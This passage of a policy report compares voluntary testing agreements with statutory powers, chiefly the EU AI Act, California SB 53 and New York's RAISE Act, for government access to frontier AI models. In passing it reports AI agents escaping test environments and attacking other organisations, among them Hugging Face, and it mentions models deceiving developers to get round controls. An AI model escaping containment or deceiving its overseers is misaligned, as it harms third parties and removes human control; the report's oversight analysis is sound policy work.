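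Officials could still order an agency to withhold its count, just as they ordered CAISI to stop publishing reports. It is therefore safer if both the agency and the developers disclose, because a lapse would then stay hidden only if both withheld the information. An order to CAISI would not remove the entry from the companies' cards, and a company that removed the entry itself would still appear in the agency's figures.

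## What the law lets governments demand, and how legal rights weaken

A developer can ignore a request from CAISI or UK AISI without breaking any law, but if it ignores one from the European Commission, the EU's executive, it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a statutory right of access to frontier models. California and South Korea also have laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, but these laws mainly give governments documents and incident reports.

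### The EU AI Act

The Act covers "general-purpose AI models", which include frontier models and many weaker ones. The European Commission explains that it applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Companies with the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", must also test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's revoked reporting order.

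Companies have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office now enforces the rules, while national authorities handle most other AI products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

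The milder of the European Commission's two main powers is to request information. Under *Article 91*, it can ask a developer for the documents the Act already requires, or for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. It must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The developer "shall supply the information requested".

The second power reaches the model itself. The procedure in the European Commission's *Article 92* works roughly like this:

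1. The AI Office consults the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.
2. It needs one of two grounds. Either the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.
3. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.
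4. The Commission requests access, giving its reasons, a deadline and a warning about fines.
5. The AI Office evaluates the model, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do it.

The Commission can ask for access through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to reach a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An ordinary API might give officials little more than a paying customer gets. The broader phrase could cover a version of the model with its safeguards off, but Article 92 doesn't mention one and a developer could dispute that reading. An implementing regulation adds detailed rules for evaluations, outside experts, and how fine proceedings open and close.

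Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses either kind of request up to €15 million or 3% of its previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It must first find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of up to €900 million.

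#### Models that are not yet on the market

The Act is much weaker before release. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. CAISI and UK AISI do their pre-deployment testing during this period.

The exemption became important after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and attacked other organisations. Some lawyers argued that the Act didn't apply because the models were still in testing. But according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that although the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting platform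 Hugging Face.

If courts accept this reading, the Commission can investigate after a model escapes, which is too late to prevent that escape. It still can't require routine tests of models that remain contained.

#### Wider powers over products

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus is best known for postponing other rules, but it also gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI "systems" (products such as chatbots) when the same company or corporate group makes both the product and the underlying model.

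For these products, the AI Office can order a company to provide access and explanations, and to keep data that officials may need. It can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company won't cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day.

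The physical search powers end at the EU's borders, so officials could search an office in Dublin but not one in San Francisco. A chatbot is also a filtered version of a model, so officials who examine it may learn a lot about its safeguards but not what the model can do without them.

### How officials have used these powers

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent those requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents companies that have to deal with the AI Office.

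One set of requests covered security, independent outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". The title probably doesn't make them optional. Under the new rules on products, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", but Article 91 has no such category and requires model developers to reply.

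The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in an interview that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). In November she told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had answered the first round and that the AI Office had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe.

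Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Virkkunen said they had done so. Yet the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). One reason, she said, was that the companies don't always know what their agents are doing. A fine can punish a company for hiding an incident, but the company can't report one it never noticed.

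Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. It therefore had not yet used Article 92 to demand a model from either company over the incidents.

European officials gained their known access to frontier models through negotiation. In May 2026, before the enforcement powers began, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without reaching an agreement, and its spokesperson would not say whether it had asked for the model (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). The EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 in September,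 after further talks.

American authorities have also used legal powers on frontier developers. The Commerce Department collected reports under Biden's order, and the FTC demanded documents and testimony in autumn 2026. The export controls of June 2026 were stronger and forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from the public, but they gave officials no new right to examine the models. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued over the controls, and the Commerce Department rescinded them by the end of June while reserving the right to reconsider (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

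Authorities have used legal powers to obtain documents and answers from frontier developers. No American or European authority is publicly known to have used such a power to make a developer hand over an unreleased model for testing.

### American states and South Korea

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, and must publish a safety framework and also publish a report with each new frontier model. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

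The definition of such an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model, for example, generally counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that hacks another company without hurting anyone could therefore fall outside the duty.

Unlike most pledges, SB 53 covers models that a company uses only in-house. Large developers must send the emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. However, SB 53 gives the state no right to run its own tests. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

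New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies less time. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies and publish yearly reports. Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

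South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must manage risks throughout a system's life and send the results to the science ministry. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand materials, and its officials can enter a company's offices and inspect its records. These investigative powers are real, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. It applies mainly to companies that ignore a corrective order, fail to label AI products or don't appoint a local representative. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

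| Law | What officials can demand or must receive | When | From whom | Maximum penalty | Does it reach the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Documents and information | On request, since 2 August 2026 | Developers with general-purpose models on the EU market | €15 million or 3% of turnover | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Access to a model, including source code | On request, if documents fall short or to investigate a systemic risk | The same developers | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes |
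| EU AI Act, powers over products | Access to the product, records and EU premises | On request or by order | Companies whose products use their own models | €15 million or 3% of turnover, plus daily penalties | Only through the product |
| California, SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of in-house risk assessments | 15 days or 24 hours for incidents, usually three months for summaries | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | No |
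| New York, RAISE Act | Incident reports | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Risk-management results, plus records in an investigation | Since 22 January 2026, with fines on hold at first | Developers above 10^26 operations, and other AI companies in an investigation | 30 million won | Not expressly |

Europe and California differ far more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. A developer with annual turnover of $20 billion could owe $600 million for one refusal in Europe. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or about 26 minutes of that developer's turnover. Fines that small work mostly through bad publicity.

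### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent law. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but UK AISI still tests those models only with the developers' consent.

Other British regulators can demand information for their own purposes. The Information Commissioner, for example, can require a developer to explain how it uses personal data. Many people consider UK AISI the most capable government testing body, but Britain has no legal power to make companies give it models so that it can test whether the models help with hacking or biological weapons.

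### Proposals in the US Congress

The FRONTIER Act has attracted more attention than any other House bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 after releasing a 269-page draft of a broader AI law in June. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the bill's main provisions would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, have a plan for handling severe risks, report safety incidents to the government, and let independent organisations review their work.

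The government would oversee this mostly indirectly, through a new under secretary of commerce for AI security who would license the organisations that assess the companies. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development directly if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). That is a drastic power to give officials who may know the model only through an assessor's report, and the secretary would have to decide how far to trust the assessors.

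Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. But by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would add audits and disclosures about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

Senators have considered more direct access. One bill would have given the government access to models 45 days before release, but an attempt to pass it failed on 29 September 2026, the day President Trump signed the voluntary accord with AI executives. A bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information on frontier models before deployment. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objects that the bill could lead to nationalisation,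 which would discourage companies from building better models. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes most AI regulation, but the objection has some merit, because the prospect of losing a model to nationalisation, like the threat of export controls, makes companies warier of officials.

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have negotiated with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a third approach. It would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary could ask for proof and send government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The government could also block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

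This would give Washington a stronger position than Brussels has, since officials could act before release. But by mid-September the senators had published no text and were still fighting over who would run the tests (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

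The American AI Security Act, which includes a 30-day NSA review, was introduced in November and was also still in committee. Bills that haven't become law expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the Democratic majorities to press for frontier safety rules but considers their scope and timing uncertain under a Republican president. On 4 December there was still no consensus on which ideas might reach a final bill, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

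CAISI has no statute of its own either. In 2024 a committee in each chamber approved a bill to write its predecessor into law, but neither bill passed. The under secretary proposed in the FRONTIER Act would give AI oversight a more permanent place in the Commerce Department, but the post alone would not protect a testing center's mandate. If Congress fixed CAISI's duties in law, a commerce secretary could no longer change them by press release. Congress could also require the center to publish its results, though officials might still classify some of them.

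### Can a legal right lapse quietly?

A government's legal power can lapse in practice without being repealed. Officials can stop using it, and companies can build or sell models in ways the law doesn't cover. People who prefer statutes to voluntary agreements often argue that a law can't just fade away because ending it takes a public vote, but only repeal requires that vote.

| How the right weakens | Does it need a vote? | Does it leave a public record? |
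|---|---|---|
| Non-enforcement | No | Usually not |
| Underfunding | Often, on the budget | The budget is public, but transfers and vacancies may not be |
| Models below the threshold | No | No |
| Officials change the threshold | Not always | Yes |
| Postponement in law | Yes | Yes |
| Federal override of state law | Yes, in Congress, unless a court does it | Yes |
| Litigation | No | Usually, through court filings and judgments |

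#### Non-enforcement

The Commission "may" request documents or evaluate a model, but it doesn't have to. If it never asks, it has no decision to publish. A regulator might hold back because it prefers cooperation, lacks evidence or fears the political consequences.

The EU has reason to worry about how the US would react to enforcement against American companies. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. The Commission may find it easier to leave an American developer alone, and outsiders would not see it make that choice. An official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with companies, which could mean either sensible regulation or a reluctance to use its powers.

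Researchers and campaigners saw this risk before enforcement began and urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. By that standard, the Commission has made a reasonable start. It sent its first requests within a month, then asked harder questions, and was preparing formal proceedings by December. It has not yet fined a developer under these powers, but four months is a short time for a case of this kind.

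Outsiders can also see little of how these requests are handled. More than six weeks passed between the first letters and Virkkunen's confirmation that OpenAI and Anthropic had received them. If the Commission had quietly dropped its questions to one company in September, the public wouldn't have known it had asked.

Some duties are easier to monitor than others. Anyone can check whether a company has published its training-data summary, and more than 30 companies were found not to have done so. But the public won't learn that a company has privately refused to answer a question about model security unless someone reveals it. The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from businesses that build on other companies' models, and both groups can go to the press if the office ignores them.

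The Omnibus goes further for products. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into one, the office must say within four months whether it will act. It must also publish its decisions on violations and binding commitments. But the four-month answer goes only to the national authority, and if the office never opens a case, it has no decision to publish.

#### Underfunding

A legislature can weaken a law by giving the regulator too little money to apply it. EU lawmakers seem to have recognised this danger. They wrote in the Omnibus that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", and they called for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But they set no sum or headcount, and they made the commitment "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the office's funding still depends on the yearly budget.

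That budget is public and requires a vote, but smaller losses are harder to see. An agency can leave posts empty or move its best testers to other work, as happened in various ways at CAISI, without changing its budget line. The effect would be greatest under Article 92, because evaluating a model takes far more skill than requesting a document. An understaffed AI Office would probably keep requesting documents but not demand access to models.

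#### Thresholds

Many AI laws identify powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them. Training computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to ability, since developers keep finding ways to make more capable models with the same amount.

Suppose that this efficiency doubles every year, and that a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. Three years later, a developer could reach the same ability with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, which is well below the thresholds in California and South Korea but just above the EU's. After a fourth year, the model would need only 6.25 × 10^24, and the EU's presumption wouldn't cover it either. The numbers are invented, but they show how a law can stop covering a dangerous ability even if no legislature amends it and no company breaks it.

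Fixed thresholds also end up covering too many models. As companies train larger models, more will exceed 10^25 operations, including some that are no longer near the frontier, and the AI Office will have to spread its staff across all of them.

The EU has two remedies. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its abilities, number of users or access to tools. This works only if officials know enough about the model to designate it. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they extend the period. Such a change would be public but would not require a vote.

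Companies can avoid some laws by choosing where to sell. A developer that keeps a model out of the EU may avoid the Commission's powers over it, even if the model could be used to attack European hospitals. Developers already release their best hacking models to small groups of partners, so leaving out European customers for a few months would look like an ordinary commercial decision.

#### Postponement

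The Digital Omnibus is the best public example of a legal duty being weakened. Strict rules for "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027 for most such systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

The Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act but kept the starting date for the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, so enforcement for those models began on 2 August as planned. Anyone who heard that the EU had "delayed the AI Act" could easily have assumed, wrongly, that the delay applied to frontier developers' models.

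Postponing the high-risk rules took a formal proposal, positions from the Parliament and the member states, and publication in the EU's Official Journal. The process gave opponents time to object, and anyone can look up what changed. South Korea's pause on fines was also public, but it shows that a government can postpone penalties without amending the duties. Companies there are still legally required to comply but have less reason to.

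#### Federal override of state laws

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have preempted state laws on how companies build AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use AI. The preemption would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal ones. Trahan's revised version would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal law. The Senate negotiators have also discussed blocking some state laws.

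A federal law that overrides state reporting duties could leave the public better or worse informed. The public loses little if a federal agency receives the same incident reports and can act on them nationwide. But if Congress cancels the state duties before the agency has the staff or rules to replace them, companies may have no one to report to for a while. Although the bill would be public, people could easily miss such a gap in its details.

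Trump has tried to do something similar without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order directing agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding federal funds from states that have them. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). He is right that the order itself can't block state laws. The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge them in court, but by May the Commerce Department's list of "onerous" laws and two other planned measures had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

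The federal threat may still discourage enforcement. A state attorney general who expects an expensive federal lawsuit, or fears losing the state's broadband money, might decide not to bring a first case against a developer. The state law would then remain in force but go unenforced, even though no court had ruled against it.

#### Litigation

Companies can also ask a court to strike down or narrow a disclosure law. In 2024, in a case brought by the platform X, a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. The state later agreed not to enforce those parts of the law. American AI developers could cite the case to argue that a duty to publish a safety framework also compels speech. It should be easier for a state to defend requiring factual incident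 reports than requiring a company's views on contested categories.

In Europe, the most likely dispute is over models in testing. If the Commission opens proceedings over the escaped agents, OpenAI or Anthropic could argue that the research exemption covers those agents. If a court agreed, the Commission would lack authority over models during much of their most dangerous period, perhaps for years, until lawmakers amended the Act. A ruling for the Commission would give legal force to its position, which now rests only on an official's interpretation.

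A legal challenge can limit how a regulator uses its powers even before the court rules. While the case is pending, the regulator may avoid sending similar demands to other companies in case it loses, and it doesn't have to tell anyone that it is waiting. A defeat is harder to hide because court cases are usually public.

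## Comparing voluntary access with statutory rights

A fair comparison of voluntary and statutory access should cover both how much access each provides now and how long it is likely to last. A voluntary testing agreement can let government testers examine an unreleased model now but end by next year. A statute may give officials much less access, but they can usually rely on it for longer.

### Scoring present access

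One rough way to compare voluntary access with statutory rights is to score each from 0 to 1 on coverage, depth and timing, then multiply the three scores.

| | Close to 0 | About 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Officials examine almost no new frontier models | They examine half of them | They examine all of them |
| Depth | They get a short safety report | They get detailed test results or an ordinary customer's use of the model | They use the model without safeguards and with the developer's help |
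| Timing | They start long after release | They finish just before release | They finish early enough to change the release |

Multiplying makes sense because strength in one area can't fully make up for weakness in another. If a developer delivers only one model in ten, officials learn little about the other nine, however well they test that one.

The scores should reflect the access officials get, not the access promised on paper. An agreement's score comes from the models that developers have recently delivered. A statute's score comes from what officials have obtained by using it, plus some credit for what they could force an unwilling developer to provide. That credit should be modest for an untested power such as the EU's right to demand a model, since nobody yet knows how quickly a developer would comply. A developer can't simply withdraw from a statute, but this advantage belongs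 only in the estimate of how long access lasts, because including it in the present score as well would count it twice.

In an invented example, an agreement and a statute both cover every frontier model (scored 1) and usually leave enough time for testing before release (0.8). The agreement gives testers the model without its safeguards (1), while the statute gives them only test results and ordinary use of the model (0.5). Multiplying the scores gives 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for the agreement and 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the statute.

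### Discounting for durability

Let *a* be the present score and *h* the yearly rate at which access lapses. If the rate is constant and lapsed access never returns, the chance that access survives for *t* years is e^(−ht). Average access over *T* years is then

**a(1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT)**

Suppose the agreement has a lapse rate of 0.4 per year, which means about a 33% chance of lapsing in any one year and an average life of two and a half years. Suppose also that the statute has a lapse rate of 0.05 per year, which means an average life of 20 years.

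| Period | Deep agreement (a = 0.8, h = 0.4) | Shallow statute (a = 0.4, h = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 5 years | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 years | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The agreement starts with twice the statute's score but stays ahead for only a little under five years. It would therefore suit a government concerned mainly with the next two or three generations of models, while the statute would be better for one that wants to monitor models for a decade.

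These results are sensitive to the inputs. Each cell below gives the agreement's average first and then the statute's.

| Change to the example | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 / 0.37 | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.31 |
| The agreement lapses half as often (h = 0.2) | 0.60 / 0.37 | 0.51 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.31 |
| The statute lapses twice as often (h = 0.1) | 0.47 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.25 |
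| The statute is deeper (a = 0.6) | 0.47 / 0.56 | 0.35 / 0.53 | 0.20 / 0.47 |
| Lapsed access returns after a year on average | 0.63 / 0.39 | 0.60 / 0.38 | 0.59 / 0.38 |

The last row changes the most and may also be the most realistic. UK AISI missed Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 but tested Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. If lapses usually end, the statute does better over ten years only when they last longer than about five years on average. The formula therefore underrates voluntary access. But averages don't show which models were missed, and a two-month gap could include the one that officials most needed to see.

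#### Evidence for the inputs

Coverage and timing could be calculated from a list of releases and the dates on which officials received each model, but governments and developers don't publish such a list. Even the terms of reviews under President Trump's June order are secret, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Assessing depth requires more judgement, since people can disagree about how to weigh using a model against receiving a good set of test results.

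The lapse rate for agreements is close to a guess. By early December 2026, CAISI's five announced agreements had run for a combined 6.3 years with no publicly known lapse. The chance of seeing no lapses over that time would be only about 8% at a lapse rate of 0.4 a year, compared with 53% at a rate of 0.1. This suggests that 0.4 is pessimistic for the American agreements, but outsiders may have missed a lapse, and a single White House decision could end all five at once.

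The evidence for laws is better, though it comes from other fields. A discussion published by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, summarises a study of federal programmes by the political scientists Berry, Burden and Howell. In its first ten years, a programme had a 4–5% chance each year of ending or changing, and about a 1% chance of ending. The 4–5% figure is close to the statute's rate in the example. However, it includes changes that may have strengthened a programme, and it may miss laws that officials stopped enforcing.

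The rate is also unlikely to be constant. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, studied US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that the risk of termination did not simply fall with age. They argue that politicians end an agency only after learning about it, so a young agency may become more vulnerable for a time. CAISI dates from 2023, so its early survival may be weak evidence about the next few years.

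### The cost of late discovery

A government that wrongly believes it still has access to a model can be worse off than one that knows it has none. The formula doesn't capture this difference, because it scores access as zero once it lapses. Officials who know they can't see a model can hire private evaluators, ask an ally, or tell hospitals to prepare for attacks that come without warning. But if they think the testers still have access, they may take the testers' silence to mean that no serious problems were found.

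Testers know immediately when a developer has not provided a model, but ministers, legislators, other agencies and allied governments may wrongly assume that it has. After the Bletchley summit, nearly six months passed before the public learned that most of the developers had reportedly not kept their promises on testing. In the meantime, anyone relying on those promises would have wrongly assumed that the testers had access.

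The invented example can account for mistaken belief by scoring each year of it at −0.5. Suppose the government takes six months to discover that the agreement has lapsed, but one month to discover that the statute has. Over five years, the agreement's average falls from 0.35 to 0.30 while the statute's stays at 0.35, which breaks the tie in the statute's favour.

The statute's advantage shrinks if it also lapses unnoticed. If officials stop enforcing it and nobody realizes for two years, its average falls to 0.32. The −0.5 is another guess, and it should depend on what a government does with its access. Being misled for six months does little harm to a body that only writes research reports, but it could do great harm to one that decides when to warn power companies.

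### Arguments for voluntary access

Officials can sign an agreement without waiting for a legislature, and American legislation on AI has been slow. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan split up their June draft because it covered so many subjects that it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but Saxena reported in mid-September that none had reached the floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". In the Senate, Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat.

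But the Bletchley promises show that access can be slow even when companies agree to it quickly. Using an existing law can also be faster than negotiating. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic about two weeks after Trump signed his voluntary testing order.

Voluntary arrangements are also more flexible. Wang and colleagues note that companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment, pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk, and use the same approach in countries with different laws. This flexibility is valuable when testing methods change every few months, and a legislature would struggle to specify today which tests a model will need in 2029. But it also lets a company carry out only part of a commitment, or carry it out in a way nobody can check. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, rates the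 voluntary commitments of frontier developers on six dimensions and finds them "failing" on four and "strained" on two. Its reasons include that companies revise the commitments on their own and that the regime has no backup if the commitments fail.

The best argument for voluntary access is its depth. CAISI often gets models with the safeguards off, and UK AISI has received specially built configurations. A developer that wants testers to succeed will explain the model's quirks and fix a broken tool. One acting under legal threat can do the minimum and have its lawyers answer testers' questions. But a law could demand more. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan for AI legislation, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents.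 Such a rule could secure the right version of the model, but a duty to be helpful would be much harder to enforce.

Companies' willingness to help the government depends on trust, and they had less reason to trust the administration after June 2026. Lau and colleagues report that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models voluntarily, after Amazon's chief executive reportedly flagged a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused because he thought the flaw was too narrow to justify withdrawing them, and the government then imposed export controls. A company in that position can't be sure that any request is voluntary. Dean Ball, who was the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the conditions for approval kept changing and that even the administration didn't know what they were.

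A statute might therefore increase trust if it limited what officials may do. Amodei accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Earlier that month he had called for mandatory testing by third parties, which suggests that companies do not always prefer voluntary schemes.

The June dispute also weakens the argument that voluntary schemes delay releases less than statutory ones. White House officials initially told WIRED that Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. Mythos 5 became available again on 26 June to roughly 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories, and the department lifted the remaining controls four days later. A legal deadline,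 like the one in Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, might have been easier for Anthropic to plan around.

### Arguments for a statute

A statute binds companies that would rather not cooperate. Twenty organisations made this argument in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They called recent voluntary commitments to transparency a step forward, but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits and safety standards set by the government. Several signatories campaign for AI regulation, but their point about unwilling companies is hard to dispute, especially since a developer with a dangerous model has the most reason to refuse a test.

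Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that few American companies are holding out, since CAISI already has agreements with five major developers. A statute would also cover Meta and any newcomer that reached the frontier without an agreement. It would have less effect on Chinese developers that publish their models for anyone to download.

Statutes are also supposed to survive elections better. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) found that presidents had never revoked about 75% of the American executive orders it studied, which were issued between 1937 and 2021, but revocations tend to follow a change of party in the White House. According to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*, Trump revoked 91 of President Biden's orders in January and February 2025 alone, 67 of them in a single document.

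An order on model access may be especially fragile. Lowande and Poznansky also find that orders with effects a successor can't easily undo, such as moving personnel or giving away government property, are about nine percentage points less likely to be revoked. Model access is easier to undo because officials need it again with every release. A new president who ends it can keep testers from seeing the next model, though they will still have what they learned from earlier ones.

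Statutory access tends to last longer than voluntary access, but American experience since 2023 does not fit that pattern neatly. Biden's compulsory reporting rule ended when Trump revoked the executive order behind it, while CAISI's voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived the same change of administration. The agreements were less politically visible and did not need to be renewed. A statute that itself required access would have been harder to remove than the executive order.

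Statutes can also expire. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress repeatedly failed to agree on renewing it. Lau and colleagues reported that agencies were expected to continue their surveillance under existing certifications until March 2027. The authority lapsed publicly while the surveillance continued, whereas model testing could stop without the public knowing.

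That ending was public, which is one of the better arguments for a statute. Campaigners knew the date in advance, legislators had to take positions, and anyone can look up what happened. There is no such record when officials simply stop enforcing a law. But even then, legislators can read the law and ask about specific provisions, while members of Congress asking about an unpublished agreement don't know what it requires.

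### Whether voluntary schemes lead to law

Companies and officials often present voluntary schemes as a first step towards regulation. Critics worry that the schemes make regulation seem unnecessary, and some experimental evidence supports this concern.

In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, then measured their support for stricter rules. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for tough regulation in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. In a working-paper version (2017), they had written that the effect appeared only when nearly all companies had joined.

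This finding is a concern for AI policy because few companies build frontier models, so near-complete participation is easy to achieve. Six signatures were enough to make the September 2026 accord look like an industry-wide agreement. But the experiments were about pollution, and they measured what people wanted, not how legislators voted. An AI incident in the news might also matter more to voters than a pledge.

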